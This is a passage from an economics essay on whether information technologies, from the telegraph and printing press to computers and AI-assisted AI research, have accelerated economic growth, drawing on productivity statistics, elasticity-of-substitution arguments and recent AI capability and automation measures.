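The loss grows with the square of the gap, so doubling the gap quadruples the loss, and the large errors before the cable caused most of it. Steinwender estimates the gain from removing them at 8% of the value of American cotton exports, with a range of 4–13%. About three-quarters of this gain comes from steadier prices and the rest from increased trade.

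That was a big improvement for a single trade but a small one for the economy. It equals about 3% of all US exports, assuming that other cotton ports gained as much as New York and that no other product gained. Exports were then roughly a twentieth of American national income, so the gain was around 0.15% of income, or about one month of growth at 2% a year. Britain would have received part of the gain.

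The estimate covers only the first year and leaves out slower effects, such as merchants later developing trading in cotton futures and keeping smaller stocks. Other studies find that the telegraph changed more than cotton prices. Wache (2023) finds that it more than doubled flows of British capital abroad. He separated the effect of a connection from the reasons for building it by using the ruggedness of the seabed, which made some cables harder to lay. Juhász and Steinwender, in *Spinning the Web*, studied the cotton textile industry and found that a connection increased trade in intermediate goods, such as yarn, more than trade in finished goods. Buyers could order intermediate goods by telegram because a few words were enough to specify them.

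All of these gains came from helping people to decide better or sooner. A merchant could learn by telegram that cotton was expensive in Liverpool, but workers still had to pick it, load it and spin it. In the economic models, explosive growth depends on machines replacing those workers, which neither the telegraph nor the printing press did.

### The industrial revolution

There has been one lasting acceleration of growth since the invention of farming, and it began in Britain in the eighteenth century, about 300 years after Gutenberg. Early presses are a poor guide to where the acceleration started. Of the fifteen countries in Dittmar's data, England had the lowest share of cities with a press by 1500, at 3 out of 165 (about 2%), compared with 14% in Italy and 16% in Germany. English printing had caught up long before factories appeared. But cheap copying was clearly not sufficient, since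 China had by then been printing books for about a thousand years without industrialising.

Economic historians usually explain the acceleration in other ways. E. A. Wrigley, in *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (2010), emphasises coal. Earlier economies got nearly all their heat and power from plants, through firewood, animal feed and human food, so the area of land limited how much energy they could use. Coal removed this limit. By 1850, replacing the coal England burned with firewood would have taken a woodland larger than the country.

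In *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009), Robert Allen argues that prices also mattered. British wages were high and British coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that used fuel and equipment to save labour. By his calculations, the spinning jenny was a good investment in England, barely worth buying in France and a waste of money in India. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider disputed part of this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* (2019). They found that the women and children who spun by hand earned very little. If so, high wages can hardly have been the reason for mechanising their work.

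Others emphasise institutions. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that after 1688 Parliament could restrain the Crown, which made property and loans to the government safer. This may be part of why Britain was a good place to invest, but it does little to explain why there were suddenly so many machines worth investing in.

Joel Mokyr gives information the largest role. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002) he argues that growth continued, although earlier bursts of invention had died away, because people increasingly understood why techniques worked and could find out what others knew. Dittmar notes that Mokyr counts printing among the most important inventions for making knowledge easier to obtain. Yet Mokyr too thinks printing's effect on the whole economy was small. His explanation also depends on scientific societies, skilled mechanics and a belief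 that knowledge should be useful, which books alone did not provide. Dittmar thinks print had a limited role in spreading industrial techniques, which mostly travelled with skilled workers.

These explanations are compatible, and the evidence does not settle how much weight each deserves. For example, cheap coal helps explain why the first engines were British, while the growth of knowledge better explains why improvement continued for two centuries and in countries without much coal. The Atlantic cable cannot have started the process, because Britain was already industrial when the cable opened, and laying it took a giant iron steamship.

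So researchers have not shown that any information technology on its own changed the growth rate of the world economy, though one may have. Dittmar's method measures the advantage of cities with presses over cities without them, so any benefit that reached both cancels out. If printing slowly increased the knowledge available to all of Europe, and that knowledge eventually made the steam engine possible, the comparison would miss printing's most important effect. The industrial revolution happened only once, so historians cannot compare it with what would have happened in a Europe that had coal but no printed books.

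## Computers in the productivity statistics

Computers are a better test of how cheap information affects growth than printing or the telegraph, because their price has fallen much further and statisticians have measured national output the whole time. If fast progress in information technology (IT) speeds up everything else, as Kurzweil claims, it should by now have affected labour productivity, the amount people produce in an hour of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *kurzweilomics revisited* notes that Kurzweil was reluctant to forecast national output from his ideas, although they imply that income growth should speed up as the Singularity approaches.

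### The Solow paradox and the boom that followed

Productivity growth in American business outside farming has changed pace four times since 1948.

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | about 2.8% | 25 |
| 1973–1995 | about 1.5% | 47 |
| 1995–2004 | about 3% | 23 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 47 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% | 32 |

The last two figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Growth was fast in the first period, when few firms owned a computer, and roughly halved just as microprocessors began to spread. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics," which became known as the Solow paradox.

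One reason is that computers were still a small part of the economy. According to the economist Arnold Kling, their contribution to productivity growth is their rate of improvement multiplied by their share of the economy. If computers improve by 20% a year and make up 1% of output, they add 0.2 percentage points. In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve, argued that computers, which were only about 2% of the capital stock, were too small a share to have much effect on growth.

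Productivity growth doubled soon afterwards. To find out how much of the rise came from computers, economists used growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. Computers raise productivity when their manufacturers get more output from the same labour and equipment, and when other firms give each worker more computing power. To estimate the second effect, economists multiply the growth in computing equipment per hour worked by that equipment's share of income. This assumes that firms earn about the same return on computers as on other investments. If they overspent on computers, as some did during the dot-com boom, the method overstates the benefit.

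*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in US productivity growth in the late 1990s to the production of computers and the use of IT. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008) similarly found that IT accounted for 59% of productivity growth between 1995 and 2000, up from 43% between 1973 and 1995. IT's share fell to 38% between 2000 and 2006, although productivity still grew by 2.5% a year. So computers probably started the boom, but other improvements did more to prolong it after 2000.

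The boom faded after about 2004. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (2013), David Byrne, Oliner and Sichel estimate that IT added 0.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1995, 1.5 points between 1995 and 2004, and 0.6 points between 2004 and 2012. Even at its peak, the fastest-improving technology on record added only 0.7 points a year more than it had before, and only for about a decade. That increase returned productivity growth to roughly its pace in the 1950s and 1960s.

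Other rich countries gained less. *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer, 2008) reports that growth in output per hour in the United States rose from 1.2% a year in 1973–1995 to 2.3% in 1995–2006, while in the fifteen countries then in the European Union it fell from 2.4% to 1.5%. European firms could buy much the same computers at similar prices. Part of the difference came from services such as retailing, which American firms reorganised more thoroughly. In Britain, output per hour grew by about 2% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and about 0.5% a year in the decade after.

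### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

American productivity rose at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but quarterly figures like this are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated the previous quarter's growth at 1.4%, then raised the estimate to 2.1%. That revision of 0.7 percentage points is as large as the difference between productivity growth in 2007–2019 and growth since.

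Annual productivity growth has slowed. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), a Polish report on the same release, gives revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. Growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1%. Productivity has still grown faster than in the 2010s, but the slowdown came while AI systems improved and more firms adopted them.

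It is hard to say how much of this growth comes from AI. *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026), a Reuters report in the Business Times, says a boom in AI spending probably drove the 4.9% annualised rise in productivity in the third quarter of 2025. But spending on AI can raise output without making anyone who uses AI more productive, because building a data centre counts towards output before its computers are in use. The report also says that American employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024. Economists linked this partly to trade and immigration policy, and partly to firms' uncertainty about how many workers they will need as they invest in AI.

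AI is also an incomplete explanation, because the current period of faster growth began in late 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT. Even if AI caused all of the 0.7-point gain in annual growth over the previous business cycle, productivity would take more than 30 years to double at the current rate.

### Why the elasticity of substitution decides the outcome

Computers can have a large effect on growth only if they make up a large share of spending, and rapid improvement can reduce that share. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it but pay less for each unit. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing becomes 100 times cheaper relative to other inputs, then

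change in relative spending = 100^(σ−1)

Suppose the price of computing falls to a hundredth of its former level. If the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs (σ) is 0.5, firms use ten times as much computing relative to other inputs, so their relative spending on it falls tenfold. If σ is 1.5, they use a thousand times as much, and relative spending rises tenfold.

In the table, computing starts at 3% of spending and improves by an assumed 35% a year, which makes it 100 times cheaper in about 15 years. The contributions to growth follow from Kling's rule.

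| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending now | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Share when 100 times cheaper | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| Share when 10,000 times cheaper | 0.03% | 3% | 76% |
| Contribution to growth now | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| Contribution when 100 times cheaper | 0.1 points | 1 point | 8 points |
| Contribution when 10,000 times cheaper | 0.01 points | 1 point | 26 points |

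The technology improves at the same speed in all three columns, so we could not work out which of these futures to expect even from a perfect forecast of chip prices for the next 30 years.

In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin (2005) applied this reasoning to Kurzweil's book. He dismissed most of the book but took its appeal to Moore's law seriously. If computers improved a thousandfold over 20 years but mostly did the same jobs as before, computing would become practically free and stop contributing to growth. But if digital methods kept replacing older ones, as they had in photography and music, a growing part of the economy would improve at the pace of Moore's law.

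His example of the second case was communications, where he put progress at 4–5% a year for decades and at 70% a year from about 1990. The 70% looks high. He illustrated it with the move from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in 15 years, but reaching one megabit a second in that time takes growth of only about 50% a year. Either rate would transform an economy if it spread widely enough.

Quiggin called the outcome a knife-edge because growth stays near 3% only if the elasticity of demand for computation is very close to one. Computing takes over the economy if the elasticity is above one and fades in importance if it is below one. (This elasticity is nearly the same as σ as long as computing is a small part of spending.) Quiggin suggested that the elasticity might stay near one because, in problems such as weather forecasting, each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much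 computing as the one before.

If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between computing and other inputs is only slightly above 1, computing's share grows slowly. At σ = 1.1, with computing improving by 35% a year, the share would take more than 20 years to double from 3%. It could therefore look steady for a long time, even if computing would eventually account for most of the total.

In 2005 Quiggin thought the elasticity of demand for IT was slightly above one. *Productivity Growth in the 2000s*, a paper from the boom years, also predicted that elastic demand would raise IT's share of spending and so boost growth. But Jones and Tonetti found that computers' share of private business income fell after the dot-com boom. Productivity growth also slowed.

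In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) says that the price elasticity of demand for computation has been close to one for decades, and asks whether AI will change that. AI companies are cutting the price of computation steeply, and their investors need demand to grow faster than prices fall. Quiggin finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected, but says that no one can tell for sure.

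### Nordhaus's seven tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) addressed the question about substitution with tests against American data. He defined the Singularity as growth above 20% a year, a threshold somewhat lower than the one for explosive growth.

His model grew out of work by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics. In 1965 Simon predicted that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, but would not greatly accelerate productivity growth. Nordhaus doubts that both could be true. His model has two inputs, labour L and information capital K, such as computers and software. All other capital counts as part of labour:

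Y = F(A·K, L)

A is the quality of information capital, which improves at a constant rate. The economy invests a fixed share of its output in more information capital. If θ is information capital's share of income, output grows at the rate

θ × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − θ) × growth of L

If σ is below 1, θ shrinks towards zero and output eventually grows only as fast as the workforce. If σ is above 1, θ approaches 1 and output becomes proportional to A·K. Investment is a fixed share of output, so K grows at a rate proportional to A, apart from depreciation. Since A rises exponentially, the economy's growth rate does too, and output grows double-exponentially in the long run.

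Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, information capital that improves by 10% a year, and σ = 1.25. Growth seems to change little for decades, but after about 70 years it rises past the top of his chart. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that innovation never speeds up in this simulation. Growth accelerates only because the fast-improving input becomes a larger part of the economy. Wages also soar, even as labour's share of income shrinks.

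One test concerns what consumers buy. The other six check the model's predictions about production.

| What should happen before a Singularity | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on goods that get cheaper fastest | Their share fell slightly, which slowed consumption growth by up to 0.1 points a year | Fails |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth in total factor productivity averaged 1.3% a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Fails |
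| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Passes |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | They got 1.5% cheaper a year in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Fails |
| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell by 0.2% a year in 2000–2012 | Fails |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% of capital in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passes |
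| Wage growth speeds up | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Fails |

Nordhaus projected the trend forward for the two tests that pass. In his simulation, growth exceeds 20% a year once capital receives about 80% of income. At the pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital. He tentatively concluded that the Singularity is not near, and suggested that economists repeat the tests as new data arrive.

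The second of these passes is weaker than it looks, because more than half of the intellectual property in 2012 was research and development, much of which has nothing to do with computers. Information-processing equipment and software together made up 5.2% of private capital in 1990 and 5.3% in 2012, so the test would fail on that narrower measure.

Capital's share of income is more interesting because it has probably continued to rise. In the third quarter of 2026, labour received 53% of the output of American nonfarm businesses, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The remaining 47% would reach 80% in about 70 years at Nordhaus's rate of increase, close to his original date. But this remainder includes depreciation and all company profits, so weaker competition could raise it as easily as computers replacing workers could.

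The dates also depend on projecting the trend in a straight line. In Nordhaus's own model, capital's share rises faster as growth accelerates, so if the model is right, his date of 2100 is probably too late.

The consumption test covers 89 categories of spending since 1929, most of which, such as food, housing and petrol, have little to do with IT. When a product's relative price rose by 10%, its share of spending typically rose by about 2%, so demand was generally inelastic. Computers were an exception, as their relative price fell by 21% a year while their share of consumer spending grew by almost 5% a year. This implies an elasticity of about 1.2 if nothing else affected demand, which is almost exactly the value in the explosive simulation. But consumers spend only a small part of their income on computers, and people who want one computer may not want many more.

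A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *link post are we approaching the singularity*, objects that Nordhaus has little data, all from a short period, and that his model makes strong assumptions about how technology changes. The most important is that σ never changes. Until about 1900, firms paid well for "lightning calculators", people who could add several columns of figures at once. Adding machines replaced them completely, but firms still needed people for everything else. If AI can do many more kinds of work than earlier machines, firms may substitute computers for workers far more readily than in the period Nordhaus studied, and his tests would detect this only after it had begun.

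### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

Quiggin reissued his review in response to a debate that began with *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, an essay by the economists Moll and Imas (2026). They accept that AI capabilities are exploding but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet that American output per head will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033.

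They ask readers to think about how rich a country will be before they choose a growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise requires 16.6%. Few people would call a tenfold rise by 2041 a modest forecast. This is a useful check, but intuition about income levels can also mislead. China's output grew by about 10% a year and quadrupled in 15 years, which few people in the 1970s would have predicted. But China could copy richer countries, which an economy at the frontier cannot do.

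Moll and Imas agree that an ordinary textbook model can produce a growth explosion once machines replace labour. They argue that in practice this would require five things:

- Firms automate quickly throughout the economy.
- People continue to spend heavily on the things machines produce.
- Firms invest enough to produce the extra output, and someone buys it.
- Cyber incidents caused by AI do not destroy much of the gain.
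- AI automates research so well that technology itself advances explosively.

The second condition is the elasticity question applied to consumers. The fifth seems stronger than necessary, because Erdil and Besiroglu's second model reached growth of 30% a year without technical progress, as long as AI workers were cheap and could do every job. So the case against double-digit growth by the 2030s depends mostly on the first three conditions, which concern how quickly firms and customers change.

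The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) argues more simply that even if AI doubled productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, total output would rise by only 20%, because those industries make up about a fifth of the American and British economies. That estimate is generous. If the elasticity of substitution between industries' outputs (σ) is 0.5 and workers stay in their present industries, the gain is only 11%. But a 20% gain would be large, since over ten years it would add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth and nearly double the present American rate.

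### Eighteen times as many researchers

Improving computers also took a growing amount of human effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, divides the research spending of chip companies and equipment makers by the wage of a skilled worker to get an effective number of researchers. Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

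"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in economic growth. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by a factor of 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

The 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. In the same 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. The returns to research were therefore about 5 doublings of transistor count per doubling of effort, far above the threshold of 1 at which automated research could sustain its own acceleration. For the economy as a whole, returns were only about 0.3. An intelligence explosion starting in research would need a field like chips, although people often cite the 18-fold figure as evidence against such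 an explosion.

With returns of 5, the hyperbolic equation gives B = 0.8 if researchers do not get in each other's way. If growth started at 35% a year and research effort rose in proportion to chip performance, chip performance would become infinite in about three and a half years, hardly longer than it takes to build a chip factory. The calculation ignores the time needed for building and experiments, and assumes that doubling the number of transistors doubles the amount of research done. If an automated researcher needs ten times the computing power to have slightly better ideas, the effective returns are much lower.

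Research into AI itself may also have lower returns. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas concluded that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. Even if progress in computing were runaway, its effect on the rest of the economy would depend on the elasticity of substitution.

### Free services and missing output

Some technologists think productivity has grown much faster than the statistics show. Nordhaus quotes Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, who argued that statisticians have no good way to measure what Silicon Valley produces. Search engines, maps and videos are often free to users, so they are counted at little or no value in national accounts.

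Nordhaus replies that businesses bought 77% of IT goods and services in 2002. If free maps help an airline or a delivery firm do more with the same staff, its measured productivity rises. Productivity gains can go unmeasured only in the part that consumers buy, about 2.5% of national output. If official figures understated productivity growth in that part by 10 percentage points a year, which he considers an upper limit, they would understate total growth by 0.25 points a year. He prints 0.025, an arithmetic error.

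His estimate for free internet services also seems too low. He assumes that 245 million adults spend 1.5 hours a day online, that a third of this time is personal, and that each personal hour is worth $9 more than what they would otherwise have done. He reports a total of $135 billion a year, but these assumptions give about $400 billion, or about 2.2% of American output in 2015. If that value built up over 20 years, the statistics missed about 0.1 percentage points of growth a year.

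The two corrected figures add up to less than 0.4 points, and they partly overlap. Productivity growth fell by about 1.5 points after 2004, so free services and badly measured prices could explain perhaps a quarter of the slowdown, and only if earlier statistics did not contain similar errors. But statisticians had also missed much of the value of antibiotics, indoor plumbing and electric light, and Nordhaus agrees with the economist Robert Gordon that those omissions were larger.

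In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), Chad Syverson tested whether unmeasured digital services explain the slowdown. If they did, countries that use more IT should show a bigger slowdown, but he found no such relationship.

### Waiting for the benefits

Another defence of computers is that a major technology takes decades to raise productivity. The economic historian Paul David made this case with the example of electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as a source of power in the American economy until 1920.

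At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which drove the same shafts and belts. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this meant rebuilding the factory, which few owners would do while the old one still made money. Manufacturing productivity finally surged in the 1920s.

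The computer boom that began five years later seemed to support David's argument. But it faded within a decade, and neither electricity nor computers raised the growth rate permanently. The comparison also gives little support to forecasts of a sudden change. The microprocessor appeared in 1971, 24 years before the boom. If AI took as long from the release of ChatGPT, its boom would start around 2046, or around 2060 on electricity's timetable. Explosive growth in the 2030s would require firms to reorganise much faster this time, which might happen if AI could do some of the reorganising itself.

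*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, links the delay in productivity gains to the way productivity is measured. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one product a day, and it moves ten of them to redesigning its work around a new technology. Output falls to 90 products a day, and measured productivity falls too, because statisticians do not count the value of the redesign. Later, all 100 workers return to production and make 120 products a day. Measured productivity is now a third higher than during the redesign, but the true gain is 20%. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

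Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimate that, after adjusting for such investments in computer hardware and software, total factor productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. If the entire gap had opened since 1995, true growth would have been about 0.7 percentage points a year faster than measured growth. This correction is substantial but far smaller than the acceleration Kurzweil's argument requires. The J-curve also makes current data harder to interpret. Until the investment pays off, weak productivity growth could mean either that firms are still investing in AI's later benefits or that the benefits are small.

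The last reply is that the record is accurate but does not apply to AI. Computers sped up calculation, drafting and the search for information, but people still chose the problems, designed the experiments and judged the results. In the growth models, such tools make each researcher more productive, but the number of researchers still does not depend on the number of machines. The seventy years of productivity data therefore come from an economy without the feedback that is supposed to cause explosive growth.

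This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it also means that cheaper computers alone are no reason to expect a break.

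## AI progress and AI-assisted research since 2023

AI companies now use their own models to do part of the research that produces the next models. This feedback did not appear in seventy years of productivity data, but it is now large enough to measure. Its contribution to AI's recent progress is harder to measure because the companies have also been multiplying their chips, staff and spending every year.

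### Growth in the inputs

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of the inputs to AI research. The computing used to train a leading model has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, doubling about every five or six months. The world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and revenue about threefold, though investors still provide most of their funding.

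Cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. At the price trends given earlier, a fixed sum buys 1.3 to 1.7 times as much computing each year. Companies must therefore have multiplied their spending on their largest training runs by roughly 2.5 to 3.5 each year, unless they let the runs last longer. AI computing has grown faster than even Kurzweil's curve, mostly because companies have spent more.

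Spending cannot keep tripling for long. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say that AI companies already invest more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined. (Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of the AI company OpenAI and Jack Clark of its competitor Anthropic.) Five more years of tripling would multiply that spending 243-fold. Power supplies and local consent also limit expansion. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

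Companies also learn to do more with the same chips. If a new method trains an equally good model with half the computing, *algorithmic efficiency* has doubled. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually estimate how much models would have improved from extra computing alone and credit the rest to better algorithms, much as economists calculate total factor productivity. Their estimates of the gain range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that new methods had helped large models much more than small ones.

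### One trend on two scales

Epoch AI, the research group behind the GATE model, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen roughly linearly since 2024, by about 14 to 15 points a year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a model's task horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half of the time. According to Chan and colleagues, the horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

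The index rises linearly and the horizon exponentially, although both describe much the same models. If the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times in a year while the index rises about 15 points, so each doubling corresponds to about five points. The horizon on a logarithmic axis then looks like the index on an ordinary axis. Neither unit is more natural, and whether AI "improves exponentially" depends partly on the choice of unit.

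An analyst can turn a straight line into an exponential, or an exponential into a hyperbola, by changing the unit of measurement. But a sudden bend appears at the same date on every smooth scale. Analysts can therefore use the index and the horizon to detect a break in trend more reliably than to identify which of the growth curves in the first section AI is following.

However, METR could hardly measure a further acceleration with its present tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

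Steady gains also look less like self-improvement once we account for the inputs. In the Epoch data that Cunningham and colleagues use, a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to the index. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, we can calculate how many points each input should add.

| Input | Growth per year | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training computing | 4 to 5 times | 9 to 10.5 |
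| Algorithms, small models | 1.5 times | 2.6 |
| Algorithms, largest models | 2.5 times | 6 |
| Algorithms, first stage of training only | 3 times | 7 |
| Algorithms, all stages, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 8 |
| Algorithms, all stages, higher estimate | 10 times | 15 |

With a threefold gain from algorithms, the total is 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index has actually risen. With a tenfold gain, it is at least 24, which is hard to reconcile with the index. This check is rough because researchers infer algorithmic progress partly from test scores and have little data on training computing since 2024. Still, ordinary growth in inputs can explain the trend. If AI progress fed strongly on itself, the same growth in inputs would add more points each year than the last, but companies have multiplied their inputs each year for a roughly constant gain.

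### Two apparent breaks

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates one break to April 2024, when the growth rate of the best score rose by 90%. It also reports a 40% acceleration in the growth of METR's time horizons in October 2024. That acceleration would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months rather than three, so the estimated size of the October break depends on how analysts fit the data.

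The change roughly coincided with reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from whether their attempts succeed. A new training method can change the trend without automated research. Automated research can hardly have caused a break in 2024, because AI still wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the start of 2025.

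The other apparent break came with Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post on a forecasting blog, examines Anthropic's estimates from its own version of the index. If the trend bends at the model Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. Moving the bend by one release more than doubles the apparent acceleration, because most of the evidence comes from a single new model.

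The post gives two reasons for caution. Mythos Preview may belong to a new class of larger models, in which case the jump came from extra computing power and the pace may fall back. Anthropic may also have tuned its models more closely to its internal tests than to public ones. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude to convert the Mythos score to Epoch's public scale and found a smaller jump. The post's author suspects errors in that calculation because one older model's score in Naam's chart does not match the published number.

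### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic points out that public tests cannot show whether AI is speeding up AI research. That takes evidence from inside the companies, and people disagree about what would count. METR (2026), a note on the Cunningham paper by two of its authors, lists rival definitions of "recursive self-improvement". Some people use the term for any feedback from models to better models, which has already begun. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic reserves it for AI that designs its own successor without human help, which has not happened.

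The companies' own figures have risen steeply. The OpenAI figure comes from a chart that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's approved code written by AI | low single digits, January 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as many, spring 2026 |
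| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50%, models of 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
| Daily spending on coding agents, median OpenAI researcher | near $0, February 2026 | about $600, late August 2026 |

The amount of code written is the least informative of these measures. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* notes that the productivity gain behind the eightfold rise is unclear. Engineers may be writing code they would not have bothered with before, or more lines for the same job.

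The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale designed by Epoch AI. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4 ("leads"), Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 ("collaborates") or above, and none has reached AL5.

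IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and Slack messages from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the index would be too high, but a constant bias would not explain a rise from 1% to 26% in half a year.

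A bigger difficulty is that the index counts tasks, not time saved. If the tasks that Claude leads once took 26% of researchers' time and now took none, while everything else took as long as before, research would be only 35% faster. The index could therefore rise sharply with little effect on the pace of progress. Near the top of the index, progress could speed up sharply even if the index rose slowly, if the last human tasks had been delaying the rest.

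People already seem to be slowing AI agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study in which employees' interactive agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) worked six times as many hours as the employees directing them. The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. If their hours include this waiting, the agents did little more than one hour of work for each hour an employee worked.

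Spending is better evidence of usefulness, because a company could use the computing for something else. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. But it did not give the share, which may still be small if it started near zero. Willison guesses that the later jump in agent spending came when staff gained access to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next model.

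An experiment by METR gives some idea of what such spending buys. It tested AI agents on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement in speed takes about $2,500 of human labour. The agents made their first improvements for less, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one small problem, but they suggest that agents find the easy improvements quickly and that spending more on the same agents does not produce the hard ones.

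### From faster staff to faster progress

Even a large gain in individual researchers' productivity may add little to overall progress, because they still have to wait for experiments and training runs. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, its staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that it would need roughly ten times that uplift to double its overall progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in labour would be enough.

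We can compare the two views by assuming that the speed of progress is proportional to staff speed raised to some power. Anthropic's estimate implies a power of about 0.19, and Redwood's about 0.43. If staff really worked four times as fast, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's view and 1.8 times on Redwood's.

Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported 1.4-fold to 2-fold gains. In a controlled study METR ran in 2025, the AI tools of the time made programmers slower.

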